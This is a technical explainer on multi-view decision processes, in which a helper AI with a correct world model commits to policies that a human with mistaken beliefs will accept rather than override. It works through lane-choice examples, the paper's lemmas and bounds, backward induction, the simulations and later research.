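# Multi-view decision processes and the helper-AI problem

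## Two agents with one goal and different models of the world

A multi-view decision process (MVDP) is a mathematical model of two agents who want the same outcome but hold different beliefs about what their actions will cause. One agent, usually an AI, has correct beliefs, while the other, usually a human, may be wrong. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, NeurIPS 2017) introduced the model to study the helper-AI problem, which is how an AI should act when it works with a human who can also act but understands the situation less well.

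Dimitrakakis and colleagues motivate their work with a car that an AI drives and a human can override. Both want the trip to go well. The AI drives competently, so the human would do best to leave it alone, but people tend to give rare events too much weight. A human who overestimates the risk of an accident may take over unnecessarily. They point out that the trip then goes worse than it could have, even though the human and the AI share a goal. To account for the human's reaction, the AI may do better to drive a little more cautiously than the facts warrant, so that the human will tolerate its driving.

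### Markov decision processes and leader-follower games

The model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward at each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

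*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent walking along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let V be the value of always walking right, starting from the middle cell. With probability 0.8 the agent gets the reward, and with probability 0.2 it faces the same problem one step later, so V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. This value depends on the probability that a step succeeds, so someone who thought it was 0.1 would value the same policy in the same corridor at about 0.53.

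With a second agent in the corridor, each agent's best policy depends on the other's, and it matters who chooses first. In a Stackelberg game, one agent (the leader) commits to a policy. The other (the follower) sees it and then picks a best response, the policy that is best for the follower given the leader's.

Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows that moving first in this way can help the leader a good deal. The leader chooses between A and B, and the follower chooses between C and D. The leader gets 2 from A and C, 4 from A and D, 1 from B and C, and 3 from B and D. The follower gets 1 from A and C or from B and D, and otherwise nothing. If they choose simultaneously, the leader plays A, which gives it more whatever the follower does, so the follower plays C and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B in advance, the follower plays D and the leader gets 3. Committing to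 B helps only because it changes the follower's choice. If the leader instead commits to an even chance of A or B, the follower is indifferent between C and D, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 3.5 if the follower chooses D. Garrido-Merchán attributes the whole gain to randomizing, but committing to B alone achieves two thirds of it.

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, studied commitment in games that unfold over many steps. A stochastic game is an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward function, who all agree on the transition probabilities. In an MVDP, the agents share the reward function but disagree about the transitions.

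### The definition

Dimitrakakis and colleagues call the helper P1 and the human P2. An MVDP consists of:

- a set of states, and a probability distribution over starting states;
- a set of joint actions (a₁, a₂), in which each agent chooses its part at the same moment as the other;
- two transition models, μ₁ and μ₂, where μᵢ(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that agent i gives to the next state s′ after the joint action (a₁, a₂) in state s;
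- one reward function ρ, which gives every state a reward between 0 and 1, the same for both agents;
- a discount factor γ.

A run of the process passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and its total reward is U = ρ(s₁) + γρ(s₂) + γ²ρ(s₃) + … . The agents agree on U for any given run but disagree about how likely each run is. So each agent has its own expected utility for a pair of policies, uᵢ(π₁, π₂), which is the average of U when the agents play π₁ and π₂ and the states follow μᵢ. Because μ₁ is correct, u₁ is what the pair will actually get on average, while u₂ is what the human expects them to get.

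The jointly optimal policy is the pair of policies that maximizes u₁. It describes what the two agents could achieve if the human also acted on the correct model. It may be unachievable, because a human with a different model has no reason to follow their part of it.

The helper commits to a policy π₁, and the human responds with the policy π₂ that maximizes u₂(π₁, π₂), the value of the pair under the human's own model. The Stackelberg utility of π₁ is u₁(π₁, π₂), the value of the resulting pair under the correct model. This is the value the helper can count on, so it looks for the policy with the highest Stackelberg utility.

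Sometimes two responses look equally good to the human but have different true values. Dimitrakakis and colleagues then assume that the human picks the worse one. In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published, a reviewer asked what a "worst-case best response" could be, since all best responses attain the same maximum. They attain the same maximum only in the human's model, and one can be much worse than another in the correct model. Because the helper cannot rely on the human to break a tie the way it wants, it has to make its preferred response strictly better in the human's eyes. The rule also means that a best policy need not exist, only policies that come arbitrarily close to an upper limit.

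### What the model assumes

Besides the shared reward, the setting rests on four assumptions:

- The helper's model of the world is correct.
- The helper knows the human's model, errors included.
- The human sees the helper's whole policy before choosing, and then plays a perfect best response by the human's own model.
- The helper has no way to correct the human's beliefs. It affects the human only by what it does in the world they share.

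Few drivers plan perfectly against a known policy. Dimitrakakis and colleagues concede that the human may not be a planner, and describe the best response as the "endpoint of an adaptive process" in which people get used to a machine and settle into the habits that suit them, given how it behaves. In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) likewise expect drivers to keep changing their behavior until they are used to an autopilot.

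This defense is in tension with the fixed model μ₂. A human who has ridden with the AI long enough to learn its habits has also had time to notice how seldom it crashes, yet in the model the human's estimate of the risk never changes. The two ideas are most compatible for rare events. A passenger can learn in a week which lane the car prefers, but a year without an accident is weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. The paper starts from the case of overestimated accident risk, which is also where the assumption is easiest to believe.

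In an MVDP, the human also keeps trusting μ₂ whatever the AI chooses to do. A passenger who knew that the AI had the better model could instead take its choice of the fast lane as a sign that the lane is safe.

Unlike earlier work on helpful machines, the model does not allow the helper to correct the other agent's beliefs. Dimitrakakis and colleagues contrast their MVDP helper, which gives no advice, with a model by Amir and colleagues, in which a teacher decides how best to advise a learner, and with experiments by Elmalech and colleagues, in which an AI advises people with an incorrect model in one-shot games. They also distinguish their work from environment design, in which one agent steers another by changing the other's rewards, which the MVDP helper does not do.

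### Disagreement about facts can divide partners as much as disagreement about goals

Giving both agents the same reward function does not rule out real conflict between them. Any two-player general-sum stochastic game can be turned into an MVDP in polynomial time and space (Lemma 1 of the paper). "General-sum" means that the players' rewards may coincide, oppose each other or do some of both. "Polynomial" means that the translation stays manageable as the game grows.

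A simple construction illustrates how this is possible, though it is not the paper's proof and covers only a certain kind of policy. It starts from a stochastic game in which player i earns rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) at each step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The new game has two copies of every original state, one with a flag up and one with the flag down. Both players earn 1 whenever the flag is up and 0 whenever it is down, so their goals are identical. They agree on the transitions between the original states and disagree only about the flag. Player i believes that after the joint action (a₁, a₂) in state s, the flag comes up with probability rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂).

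Player i then expects a reward of 1 × rᵢ from the flag, the same as in the original game. The reward arrives one step later, which multiplies every total by γ, so each player still ranks the policies in the same order. The players therefore conflict as much as they did in the original game, even though both want the flag up.

In the extreme case, two doctors both want their patient to recover, but one is certain that drug A cures the disease and drug B does nothing, while the other is certain of the reverse. They are as opposed over the choice of drug as two players in a zero-sum game.

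The construction works for policies that ignore the flag. If the players could let their later actions depend on it, they could in effect bet with each other. Suppose one expects the flag to be up and the other expects it to be down. Both would like a plan that favors the first player when it is up and the second when it is down, since each expects to win. The original game offers no such bet, so the two games would no longer match.

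Conversely, a finite game whose players hold inconsistent beliefs can be rewritten as one with consistent beliefs and different utilities (Myerson 1991, cited in Gal and Pfeffer's 2014 *Networks of Influence Diagrams*). This is possible because expected utility multiplies probabilities by payoffs, so doubling an outcome's payoff affects a choice in the same way as doubling its probability.

One reviewer drew the natural conclusion from Lemma 1 that the different views make the MVDP "effectively general-sum" although the reward is shared. An AI that only watches a human reach for the wheel may be unable to tell whether the human fears accidents too much or just dislikes speed. In an earlier preprint on the same problem, *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) write that the disagreement may come from the human's biases and limited rationality or from misaligned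 models of the reward.

It may not matter which of these is true if the helper only plans around the human. It matters a lot once the helper can share evidence, because evidence can change beliefs in a way that it can't change goals. The economics paper *Slow persuasion* (2019) studies a principal who controls how much an agent learns over time, including a case where the two share preferences and differ only in their starting beliefs, such as a planner and a public divided over climate policy. If information is valuable and the principal is patient enough, the principal provides all of it, whatever the starting beliefs. The helper in an MVDP can't provide information this way, so it has to work with the beliefs the human already has.

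### Three lanes

A small invented example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows what the helper can do. A car can take a fast, middle or slow lane, with a reward for arriving of 10, 8 or 5 respectively. An accident carries a penalty of 30, and the car gets no reward for arriving. The human believes an accident is ten times as likely as it is.

| Lane | Pay on arrival | True risk | True value | Risk the human believes | Value the human sees |
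|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2% | 9.2 | 20% | 2 |
| Middle | 8 | 1% | 7.62 | 10% | 4.2 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The true value of the fast lane, for instance, is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.2, while the human computes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The AI chooses a lane, and the human can accept it or override the AI and choose another. Overriding takes effort, which reduces the shared reward by 1. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call this kind of game an intervention game.

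The jointly optimal policy is to take the fast lane without an override, which yields 9.2. An AI that follows its part of this policy, as if the human's model were correct, chooses the fast lane. The human expects 2 from staying in that lane and 4 from moving to the slow lane (5 minus a penalty of 1 for the override). The human therefore overrides, and both get 4. A human driving alone would have chosen the slow lane without an override and got 5, so the competent AI has made the trip worse.

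The AI has done so because its model is better than the human's. An AI with the human's mistaken beliefs would have chosen the slow lane, the human would have accepted, and they would have had 5. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, the research group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems concludes from its own results that making one agent more accurate can lower the joint result unless that agent allows for the other's errors.

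If the AI commits to the middle lane, the human expects 4.2 from accepting and 4 from overriding, and so accepts. The true value is 7.62, nearly twice what the fast lane yielded. The human would also accept the slow lane, but that would yield only 5. The middle lane therefore has the highest Stackelberg utility of the three, though an AI that chooses between lanes at random can do slightly better.

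The margin is thin, so the result depends heavily on how well the helper knows the human. If the human put the risk in the middle lane at 11% instead of 10%, that lane would look worth 3.82, the human would override, and the pair would be back at 4. The result also depends on the cost of overriding. If that cost were 0.5, moving to the slow lane would look worth 4.5 and the human would reject the middle lane. No fixed choice would then serve the AI better than taking the slow lane itself.

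### Why commitment matters

The middle lane works because the human knows that the AI will take it. Suppose the AI and the human choose at the same moment, with no commitment. If the human overrides, the AI's choice makes no difference. If the human accepts, the AI expects 9.2 from the fast lane, 7.62 from the middle and 5 from the slow. So the AI's best choice is the fast lane as long as there is any chance that the human will accept. The human can work this out, and the human's best response to the fast lane is to override.

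An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. If there were any chance that the human would accept, the AI would choose the fast lane, and the human would then override for certain. In every equilibrium, therefore, the human overrides to the slow lane, and the pair gets 4. A promise to take the middle lane does not help if the AI can still break it. If the human trusted the promise, the AI would switch to the fast lane, because under the correct model that would be better for both of them. The human would anticipate this and override.

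Commitment removes this temptation only if the human can see what the AI has committed to. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. In the three-lane example, the human would only need to see which lane the AI has chosen before deciding whether to override. On a longer drive, the human has to know the AI's policy for the rest of the road, because whether they take over now depends on what they expect the AI to do several turns later. To keep the problem simple, Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume the human knows the policy, and they leave play without commitment to future work.

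## What the helper can gain, and how its policy is computed

In the lane example, the jointly optimal policy was worth 9.2, a commitment to the middle lane 7.62 and the naive choice of the fast lane 4. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that in every MVDP the jointly optimal policy is worth at least as much as the best commitment, which is worth at least as much as the naive policy (Lemma 2). In the naive policy, the helper plays its half of the jointly optimal pair as if the human's model were correct. The first inequality holds because no pair of policies beats the jointly optimal pair under the correct model, and the second because the naive policy is one of the commitments open to the helper. So a helper that knows the human's model can never do worse by using it, though the lemma doesn't establish how much better it can do.

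### The cost of ignoring the human's errors

Lemma 4 limits what the naive policy can lose. It uses the model gap ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖. For each state and joint action, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two models give to each next state. The largest of these sums is the gap. If ū is the value of the jointly optimal policy, the naive policy's Stackelberg utility is at least

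ū − 2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's simulations, (1 − γ)² is 0.0025, so Lemma 4 bounds the naive policy's loss at 800 times the model gap. (In Dimitrakakis and colleagues' own copy of the paper, an extra factor of γ makes this 760.) Rewards of at most 1 per step cannot add up to more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so once the gap passes 0.025, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is uninformative. If the models differ only in the risk of an accident, the gap is twice the difference in risk, because a higher chance of an accident means an equally lower chance of none. A human who overestimates the risk per step by 1.25 percentage points therefore produces a gap of 0.025.

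Two of the three NIPS reviewers of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues found its bounds hard to interpret. One got no intuition for how tight they were, and the other could not tell whether they were "non-trivial". The arithmetic supports their concerns for discount factors near 1.

Some of the looseness is avoidable. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) tighten the standard limit on how far the value of one policy can differ between two models. The usual proof adds a new error at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds a probability of 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the two models still agree, which shrinks by at most a fixed fraction at each step. Their limit is exact, and they give a pair of models that reaches it. In the first model, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the second it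 has a small probability at each step of slipping into a worthless state that it never leaves. A driver who overestimates the risk of a crash has a model much like the second.

The naive policy can lose at most twice this difference, since the human may both undervalue the jointly optimal pair and overvalue their own response. With Lobel and Parr's limit in place of the one in Lemma 4, a model gap of 0.025 causes a loss of at most about 7.7 out of 20. The limit stays informative up to a gap of about 0.105, or an error of about 5 percentage points per step. This improves on Lemma 4 but still covers only fairly small errors.

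### Influence and policy distance

The two models may differ most about things that the agents' choices hardly affect. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore also measure how much an agent's actions matter. The influence of agent i in model μⱼ at state s is the most that agent i can change the next-state probabilities by switching actions while the other agent's action stays the same:

Iᵢ,ⱼ(s) = max ‖μⱼ(· | s, aᵢ, b) − μⱼ(· | s, aᵢ′, b)‖,

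where the maximum runs over agent i's actions aᵢ and aᵢ′ and the other agent's action b. Suppose that an AI can brake early or late, and that the only possible outcomes are a crash and no crash. If the true risks are 1% and 2%, the AI's actual influence is 0.02. If the human believes they are 10% and 20%, the AI's influence in the human's model is 0.2, ten times as large.

In each state, the difference between two policies of the same agent is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each action, multiplied by the agent's influence there. The distance between the policies is the largest such difference over all states. By Lemma 3, if one agent changes its policy and the other does not, the pair's value in a given model changes by at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the distance between the old and new policies in that model. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 380.

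Lemma 3, applied to the human, gives another limit on the naive policy's loss (Corollary 1), which depends on the distance between the human's actual response and the one assumed in the AI's plan. If the human is certain to take a different action in some state, the differences in action probabilities add up to 2. The limit is then below 20 only if the human's influence in such states is below about 0.026. A human who can take the wheel has far more influence than that. The same limit holds for the best commitment (Corollary 2), and Dimitrakakis and colleagues concede that this result does not by itself suggest that committing has any advantage over the naive policy.

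### A guaranteed gain over the naive policy

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the helper is sure to gain from knowing the human's model. Suppose the helper plays the naive policy π̄₁ and the human responds with π̂₂. If the human were certain to keep playing π̂₂, the helper could switch to its own best response, π̂₁, and gain Δ. But a full switch might change the human's response. So in each state the helper follows π̄₁ with probability α and π̂₁ with probability 1 − α, keeping α large enough that the human's response stays the same.

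How far the helper can move from π̄₁ toward π̂₁ depends on δ, the margin by which the human prefers π̂₂ to every other deterministic policy when the helper plays π̄₁. Let D₁ be the distance between π̄₁ and π̂₁ in the correct model and D₂ the distance in the human's model. Moving toward π̂₁ may lower the value the human assigns to π̂₂ and raise the value of an alternative. By Lemma 3, each value changes by at most (1 − α)D₂γ/(1 − γ)². The human has no reason to switch as long as these changes add up to less than δ, so the helper can safely raise 1 − α to about δ(1 − γ)²/(2γD₂).

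The helper has then covered only part of the way to π̂₁. By Lemma 3 again, this time in the correct model, it falls short of the full gain Δ by at most αD₁γ/(1 − γ)². Putting in the largest safe step gives a gain over the naive policy of at least

Δ − γD₁/(1 − γ)² + (δ/2)(D₁/D₂).

The guarantee grows with the human's margin of preference and with the ratio of the change's real effect to its perceived effect. It is therefore strongest when the helper's changes have a large effect that the human hardly notices. The ratio falls when the human overestimates a risk, as in the braking example, where it is 1/10.

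This formula often guarantees no gain. By Lemma 3, Δ can never exceed γD₁/(1 − γ)², so without the δ term the formula gives zero or less. The safe step can also be tiny, since with γ = 0.95, δ = 1 and D₂ = 1, the helper may shift only about 0.13% of its probability toward the better policy. Much of this weakness comes from the method of proof. With a single decision, the mixture gains exactly (1 − α)Δ, which is positive whenever δ and Δ are. The formula also needs an upper limit that the paper does not state. Since 1 − α cannot exceed 1, the helper cannot gain more than Δ this way, however little the human notices.

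Theorem 1 does not apply to the lane example. The human responds to the fast lane by overriding, after which the AI's choice makes no difference, so Δ is 0. The AI gains in this example by changing the human's response, but the theorem covers only gains that leave the response unchanged. The theorem is better suited to a case where the human insists on a mountain road for fear of the motorway, and the AI stops preparing for the motorway and fits snow chains.

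### Why the best commitment is hard to compute

If both agents have the same model, finding the best policies is an ordinary MDP problem, which computers solve efficiently. If their models differ, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is because Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment in a stochastic game is NP-hard, and any such game can be turned into an MVDP in polynomial time (Lemma 1).

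Letchford and colleagues show this for leaders with no memory of earlier steps, with a fixed amount of memory and with unlimited memory. For unlimited memory, they start from the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In their game, each item is a concession that the leader can extract from the follower with a threat, which benefits the leader and leaves the follower with a loss. The follower can leave at the start and take a fixed loss, and does so if the concessions would add up to a larger one. The leader therefore has to pick the most valuable set of concessions that the follower will accept. An AI driver faces a similar problem if a human can take over for the whole trip and each useful maneuver uses up some of that human's patience.

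Letchford and colleagues also found that a leader with unlimited memory can approximate the best commitment in polynomial time if it can signal to the follower what to do. Their method does not carry over directly to an MVDP, where the players disagree about the transitions.

The best policy may also need memory. In an MDP, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call such a policy dominating and prove that an MVDP may not have one (Theorem 2). In their counterexample, the best policy depends on which states the agents have already visited.

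*Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) illustrates how this can happen with a two-room game credited to Jean-Marie and colleagues. The leader earns 1 for every step in which the follower stays put, but the follower gets a small bonus for moving. The leader can keep the follower in the first room by threatening a large enough penalty in the second. With γ = 0.95, the leader then earns 20 when play starts in the first room but only 19 when it starts in the second, because the follower has to be driven out first. If the leader threatens the penalty in the first room instead, the two values swap. No fixed rule for each room earns 20 from both starting points, but a leader that remembers where play began can do so by always threatening the penalty in the other room.

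### Backward induction

Since the exact problem is hard, Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method, backward induction, which starts at the last time step and works toward the first:

1. At the last step, the value of each state is its reward, for both agents.
2. One step earlier, compute two Q-values for every state and joint action. Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) is the reward in s plus γ times the average value of the next state, with agent i's own model supplying the probabilities and agent i's own values for the states that follow.
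3. For each human action a₂, find the probabilities over the AI's actions that make the average of Q₁ as high as possible, subject to a₂ giving the human at least as high an average of Q₂ as any other action.
4. Compare the results, and keep the human action that gives the AI the highest value, together with the AI's probabilities for it.
5. Record what this choice is worth in each agent's model, and repeat from step 2 for the time step before.

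Each problem in step 3 is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Standard software solves such problems quickly. Letchford and colleagues credit this way of finding the best commitment in one-shot games to Conitzer and Sandholm, among others. The helper's policy generally changes from one time step to the next. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also describe a deterministic version, in which the AI picks a single action instead of assigning probabilities to actions.

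The lane example has only one decision, so one round of the method solves it. Suppose the AI takes the fast lane with probability p and otherwise the middle lane, and the human knows p but must decide before seeing which lane the AI picks. The human estimates that accepting is worth 2p + 4.2(1 − p) and overriding to the slow lane is worth 4, and so accepts if p is at most 1/11. The true value rises with p, so the linear program for "accept" sets p to 1/11, which gives (9.2 + 10 × 7.62)/11, or about 7.76. Mixing in the slow lane does not help. The program for "override to the slow lane" gives only 4, and the human would never override to a faster lane. The AI therefore gains 0.14 over always taking the middle lane.

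At p = 1/11, however, the human is indifferent, and under the paper's tie rule they override. The value then falls to 4, so the AI can only approach 7.76 by choosing p slightly below 1/11. Under the usual convention, which Garrido-Merchán follows, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so a best commitment exists. The linear programs in Dimitrakakis and colleagues' algorithm also treat ties this way, since they require only that the intended action be at least as good for the human as any other. To follow the paper's own tie rule, the helper would have to add a small margin to that requirement.

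A margin also makes sense because the helper may be slightly wrong about the human. If there is more than about a 4% chance that the human would accept the middle lane but reject the mixture, the helper does better by always taking the middle lane.

### Where backward induction goes wrong

When there is more than one step, the method can do much worse than the best commitment. Suppose the human first chooses between a back road, which both agents value at 4, and the motorway. On the motorway, the AI picks the lane and the human cannot override that choice. The lanes have the same values as before, and there is no discounting.

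Backward induction starts with the AI's choice of lane on the motorway. The human has no decisions left there, so the AI is unconstrained and picks the fast lane, which has a true value of 9.2. The human believes this choice is worth only 2. At the earlier step, the human therefore prefers the back road, worth 4, and the pair gets 4. If the AI had committed to the middle lane, the human would have expected 4.2 from the motorway and taken it, for a true value of 7.62.

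The middle lane is worth choosing only because it affects the human's earlier decision. Once the car is on the motorway, that decision has been made, and the fast lane is better. The algorithm lets the helper commit within each time step but computes each later step as if the human's earlier choices were already settled, so it never finds commitments of this kind. The loss depends on how bad the human's alternative is. If the back road were worth 2.1, the human would still take it and the pair would get 2.1, while committing to the middle lane would still yield 7.62. The example supports one reviewer's complaint about Dimitrakakis and colleagues' method, which was that it comes with no guarantee on how far it falls short.

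Another reviewer doubted that backward induction could work here at all. By Lemma 1, an MVDP can be as hard as a general-sum game. Such games often have several equilibria with different values, so it is unclear which value to pass back to the previous step. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) similarly notes that the method works for two-player zero-sum games, where each game has a single value, but has no counterpart for general-sum games.

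Commitment largely answers this objection. The helper chooses first, and a tie rule settles what the human does when indifferent, so each step has a definite value. But backward induction still fails in the two-stage example, even though each step has exactly one solution, because the values it passes back are those of a helper that will do whatever is best later on. A helper that had committed to something else would do better.

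Dimitrakakis and colleagues acknowledge this in their paragraph on optimality. They describe the computed policies as subgame perfect, meaning that each is optimal from every point onward, including points that play never reaches. They add that "the optimal continuation may depend on previous decisions", so the principle that makes backward induction exact in an MDP does not hold. They note that restoring it would require treating the helper's entire remaining plan as part of the current state. In the two-stage example, subgame perfection prevents the AI from promising the middle lane.

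Later work confirms that the problem is general and offers ways around it. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) prove that choosing the leader's best rule one stage at a time can produce a worse commitment than the leader could have made, even with correct values for the follower's future. They test this on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or letting it continue. Over six stages, the leader earned 1 with backward induction and 4.67 with their method. The two methods earned the same on benchmarks where the players' interests fully coincided or fully conflicted, but an MVDP can fall anywhere between those extremes.

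Their method tracks every situation the follower could have brought about under the leader's plan so far, along with what each player has earned. It works out the follower's response only once the plan is complete, so a promise about a late step can influence an early decision. This takes far more computation than backward induction. On a six-step cooperative benchmark, the version that remembers past play needed 208.6 seconds to find the value that backward induction found in 0.09 seconds. Kudo and Akimoto instead start from a complete leader policy and accept a change only if it improves the policy's value after the follower responds to the whole policy. Both methods assume that the leader and the follower agree on the transition probabilities, so a helper in an MVDP would need a version that evaluates its own value and the human's response under different models.

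## Simulations, and later work that drops the model's assumptions

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested backward induction on two simulated intervention games, in which the human can override the AI's action but incurs a penalty for doing so. Without the penalty, the human might ignore the AI and act alone.

Any MDP can become an intervention game. The AI gets the original actions, and the human gets the same actions plus the option of doing nothing. Every human action except doing nothing carries a penalty, even one the AI was about to take anyway.

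### The highway and the shelter

In the first task, a car drives on a highway where faster lanes have a higher risk of an accident. The human overestimates that risk by some factor and so prefers a lane that is slower than the best one. The second task adapts a game by Guo and colleagues. On a 5×5 grid, the AI and the human look for food, which appears at random in one of five places, and maintain a shelter that may otherwise collapse. Finding food earns a reward, and a collapsed shelter brings a penalty. The human overestimates the chance that a move will go wrong, especially a diagonal one. An error parameter controls how random the human believes the moves to be.

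Each run lasted 100 steps, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Dimitrakakis and colleagues first varied the human's error, with the cost parameter at 0.15 on the highway and 0.1 on the grid. They then varied the cost, with the error at a factor of 25 on the highway and at 0.25 on the grid. They compared six conditions:

| Condition | How the agents behave |
|---|---|
| OPT | Both agents act on the correct model |
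| MIXED | The AI knows the human's model and may choose actions at random |
| PURE | The AI knows the human's model and picks a single action in each situation |
| STAT | The AI takes the best of the rules that PURE produced for the first 25 steps and uses it throughout |
| NAIVE | The AI wrongly assumes that the human's model is correct |
| HUMAN | Both agents act on the human's wrong model |

The three conditions in which the AI knew and used the human's model (MIXED, PURE and STAT) did considerably better than NAIVE and HUMAN. MIXED did slightly better than the other two. PURE and STAT did about equally well, which Dimitrakakis and colleagues take as a sign that backward induction usually settles on a rule that no longer changes from step to step.

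When the penalty for overriding was small, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN. The human kept overriding the naive AI, so the pair followed the human's policy, as in HUMAN, but also incurred override penalties that were absent in HUMAN.

As the cost of overriding rose, every condition except HUMAN came closer to OPT, because the human took over less often. Knowing the human's model therefore matters less when that cost is high. In the lane example, once an override costs more than 3, the human tolerates even the fast lane, and a naive AI gets the full 9.2. The grid results are clearer evidence of this than the highway results, because on the highway one parameter sets both the cost of overriding and the cost of driving slowly, so their effects can't be separated.

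One NIPS reviewer called the experiments "cursory" and found it nearly impossible to work out what was going on in them. Another wanted many more experiments, possibly with real-world data, because the algorithm only approximates the best commitment. A third thought the experiments complemented the theory nicely. All three reviewed the submitted draft, which differs from the published paper in at least its formula for the override cost.

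The simulated human best-responds perfectly, as the AI's model of them assumes. The results therefore show how much the algorithm gains when the paper's assumptions hold. More experiments of the same kind would not have settled whether the method works with people. Later work has relaxed the assumptions one or two at a time.

### Learning the human's model

In their earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis and colleagues developed helper algorithms for different assumptions about what the AI knows. They report from experiments that the AI can be useful even if its beliefs about the human's model are inaccurate. An inaccurate model does no harm if it still predicts what the human will do. A small error can matter when it changes that prediction, as it could in the lane example, where one percentage point in the human's estimate of a risk decides whether they accept the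 middle lane.

Duroselle (2017), an intern under Dimitrakakis, tried to recover the human's transition probabilities from their responses to various AI policies in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design*. Choosing the most likely model from a short list worked well, but standard inverse reinforcement learning methods failed to predict the human's later behavior. Duroselle also found that some models produce the same behavior in every situation, so the AI can't distinguish them by observing the human. It can still predict the human's behavior by identifying which group of equivalent models contains the human's model.

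In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) built an AI that learns about the human while the two work together. A "centaur" is a human and an AI acting as one decision-maker. At each step, the AI proposes an action, and the human sees it and either allows it or incurs a penalty to override it. Çelikok and colleagues argue that people can often see what a machine is about to do but don't know its whole policy.

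The human still has to assume something about the AI's later actions. In this work, the simulated human assumes that the AI will act just as they would from the next step on. They use their own model to compare the value of the proposed action with that of the action they prefer, and override the AI if the difference exceeds the cost of overriding.

Commitment doesn't help the AI with such a human, because its real plans don't affect what the human expects. Given the choice between the back road and the motorway, this human would take the motorway, expecting the AI to use the slow lane, and the AI could then use the fast lane. This is the best outcome under the correct model, but it depends on the human misjudging the AI. A real driver would probably stop expecting the slow lane after a few trips.

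Çelikok and colleagues reused the food-and-shelter task but told the AI neither the human's error nor the override cost. Every move fails with probability 0.1. The human overestimates this probability by the error for ordinary moves and by twice the error for diagonal ones. The error was 0.45, so the human thinks that an ordinary move fails with probability 0.55 and that a diagonal move always fails. The override cost was 0.05. In runs of 100 steps with 19 random seeds, the AI inferred the human's model in about the first 10 steps. It consistently earned more reward than a naive AI and more than the human alone, because in some states it could get the human to allow diagonal moves.

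The AI learned so quickly partly because the true error and cost lay within the ranges it considered from the start, and partly because the simulated human never acted at random. Each response therefore ruled out every model that predicted a different one. People are less consistent, so an AI would need more evidence to learn as much about them.

The researchers also swapped the models, so that the human's was right and the AI's was wrong. A naive AI did very badly, because the human kept overriding it. The learning AI soon did about as well as the human would have done alone. It didn't need to find out which model was right, only what the human would allow. For the same reason, it would give way to a mistaken human who could override it with little effort.

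The method also covers disagreements that aren't about transition probabilities. In another task, a person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation when the route passes a doughnut shop. When the penalty for overriding the AI was at most 0.2, the person took over whenever the two disagreed. At 0.4 or more, the AI could take the shortest route to the restaurant. Between those values, the AI tried the shortest route, the person overrode it, and the AI then switched to a compromise like the middle lane, a detour that took two more steps but avoided the doughnut shop.

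### When changing the human's mind costs too much

In those experiments, both agents could see the state they were in. Çelikok and colleagues also analyze tasks in which the agents can't, so they may disagree about the current state as well as what will happen next. In their example, a rover has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. It can measure a rock from a distance, but the readings are less reliable from farther away. The AI correctly believes the sensor is good and wants to measure every rock from the starting point, while the human believes the sensor is poor and wants to drive to each rock first.

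The AI could try to persuade the human by measuring the same rock repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor is right 95% of the time but the human thinks it is right only 51% of the time. Starting from even odds, one good reading makes the AI 95% sure that a rock is good. The human needs about 55 more good readings than bad ones to be 90% sure, and in that time the rover could have visited every rock.

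Çelikok and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the two agents' beliefs converge. In the rover's task, driving reveals nothing about the rocks, so only measurements can bring the beliefs together, and each one takes time. Unlike the helper in an MVDP, the rover's AI can correct the human's beliefs, but doing so isn't always worthwhile.

### A human who keeps changing

Radanovic and colleagues consider a human whose policy changes over many episodes in ways the AI can't predict. They use one transition model, which the AI knows, and do not model the human's beliefs. The human may depart from the best policy for any reason. In each episode, the human and the AI choose their policies without knowing each other's, and afterwards each sees what the other chose. They require the human's policy to change only slightly from one episode to the next.

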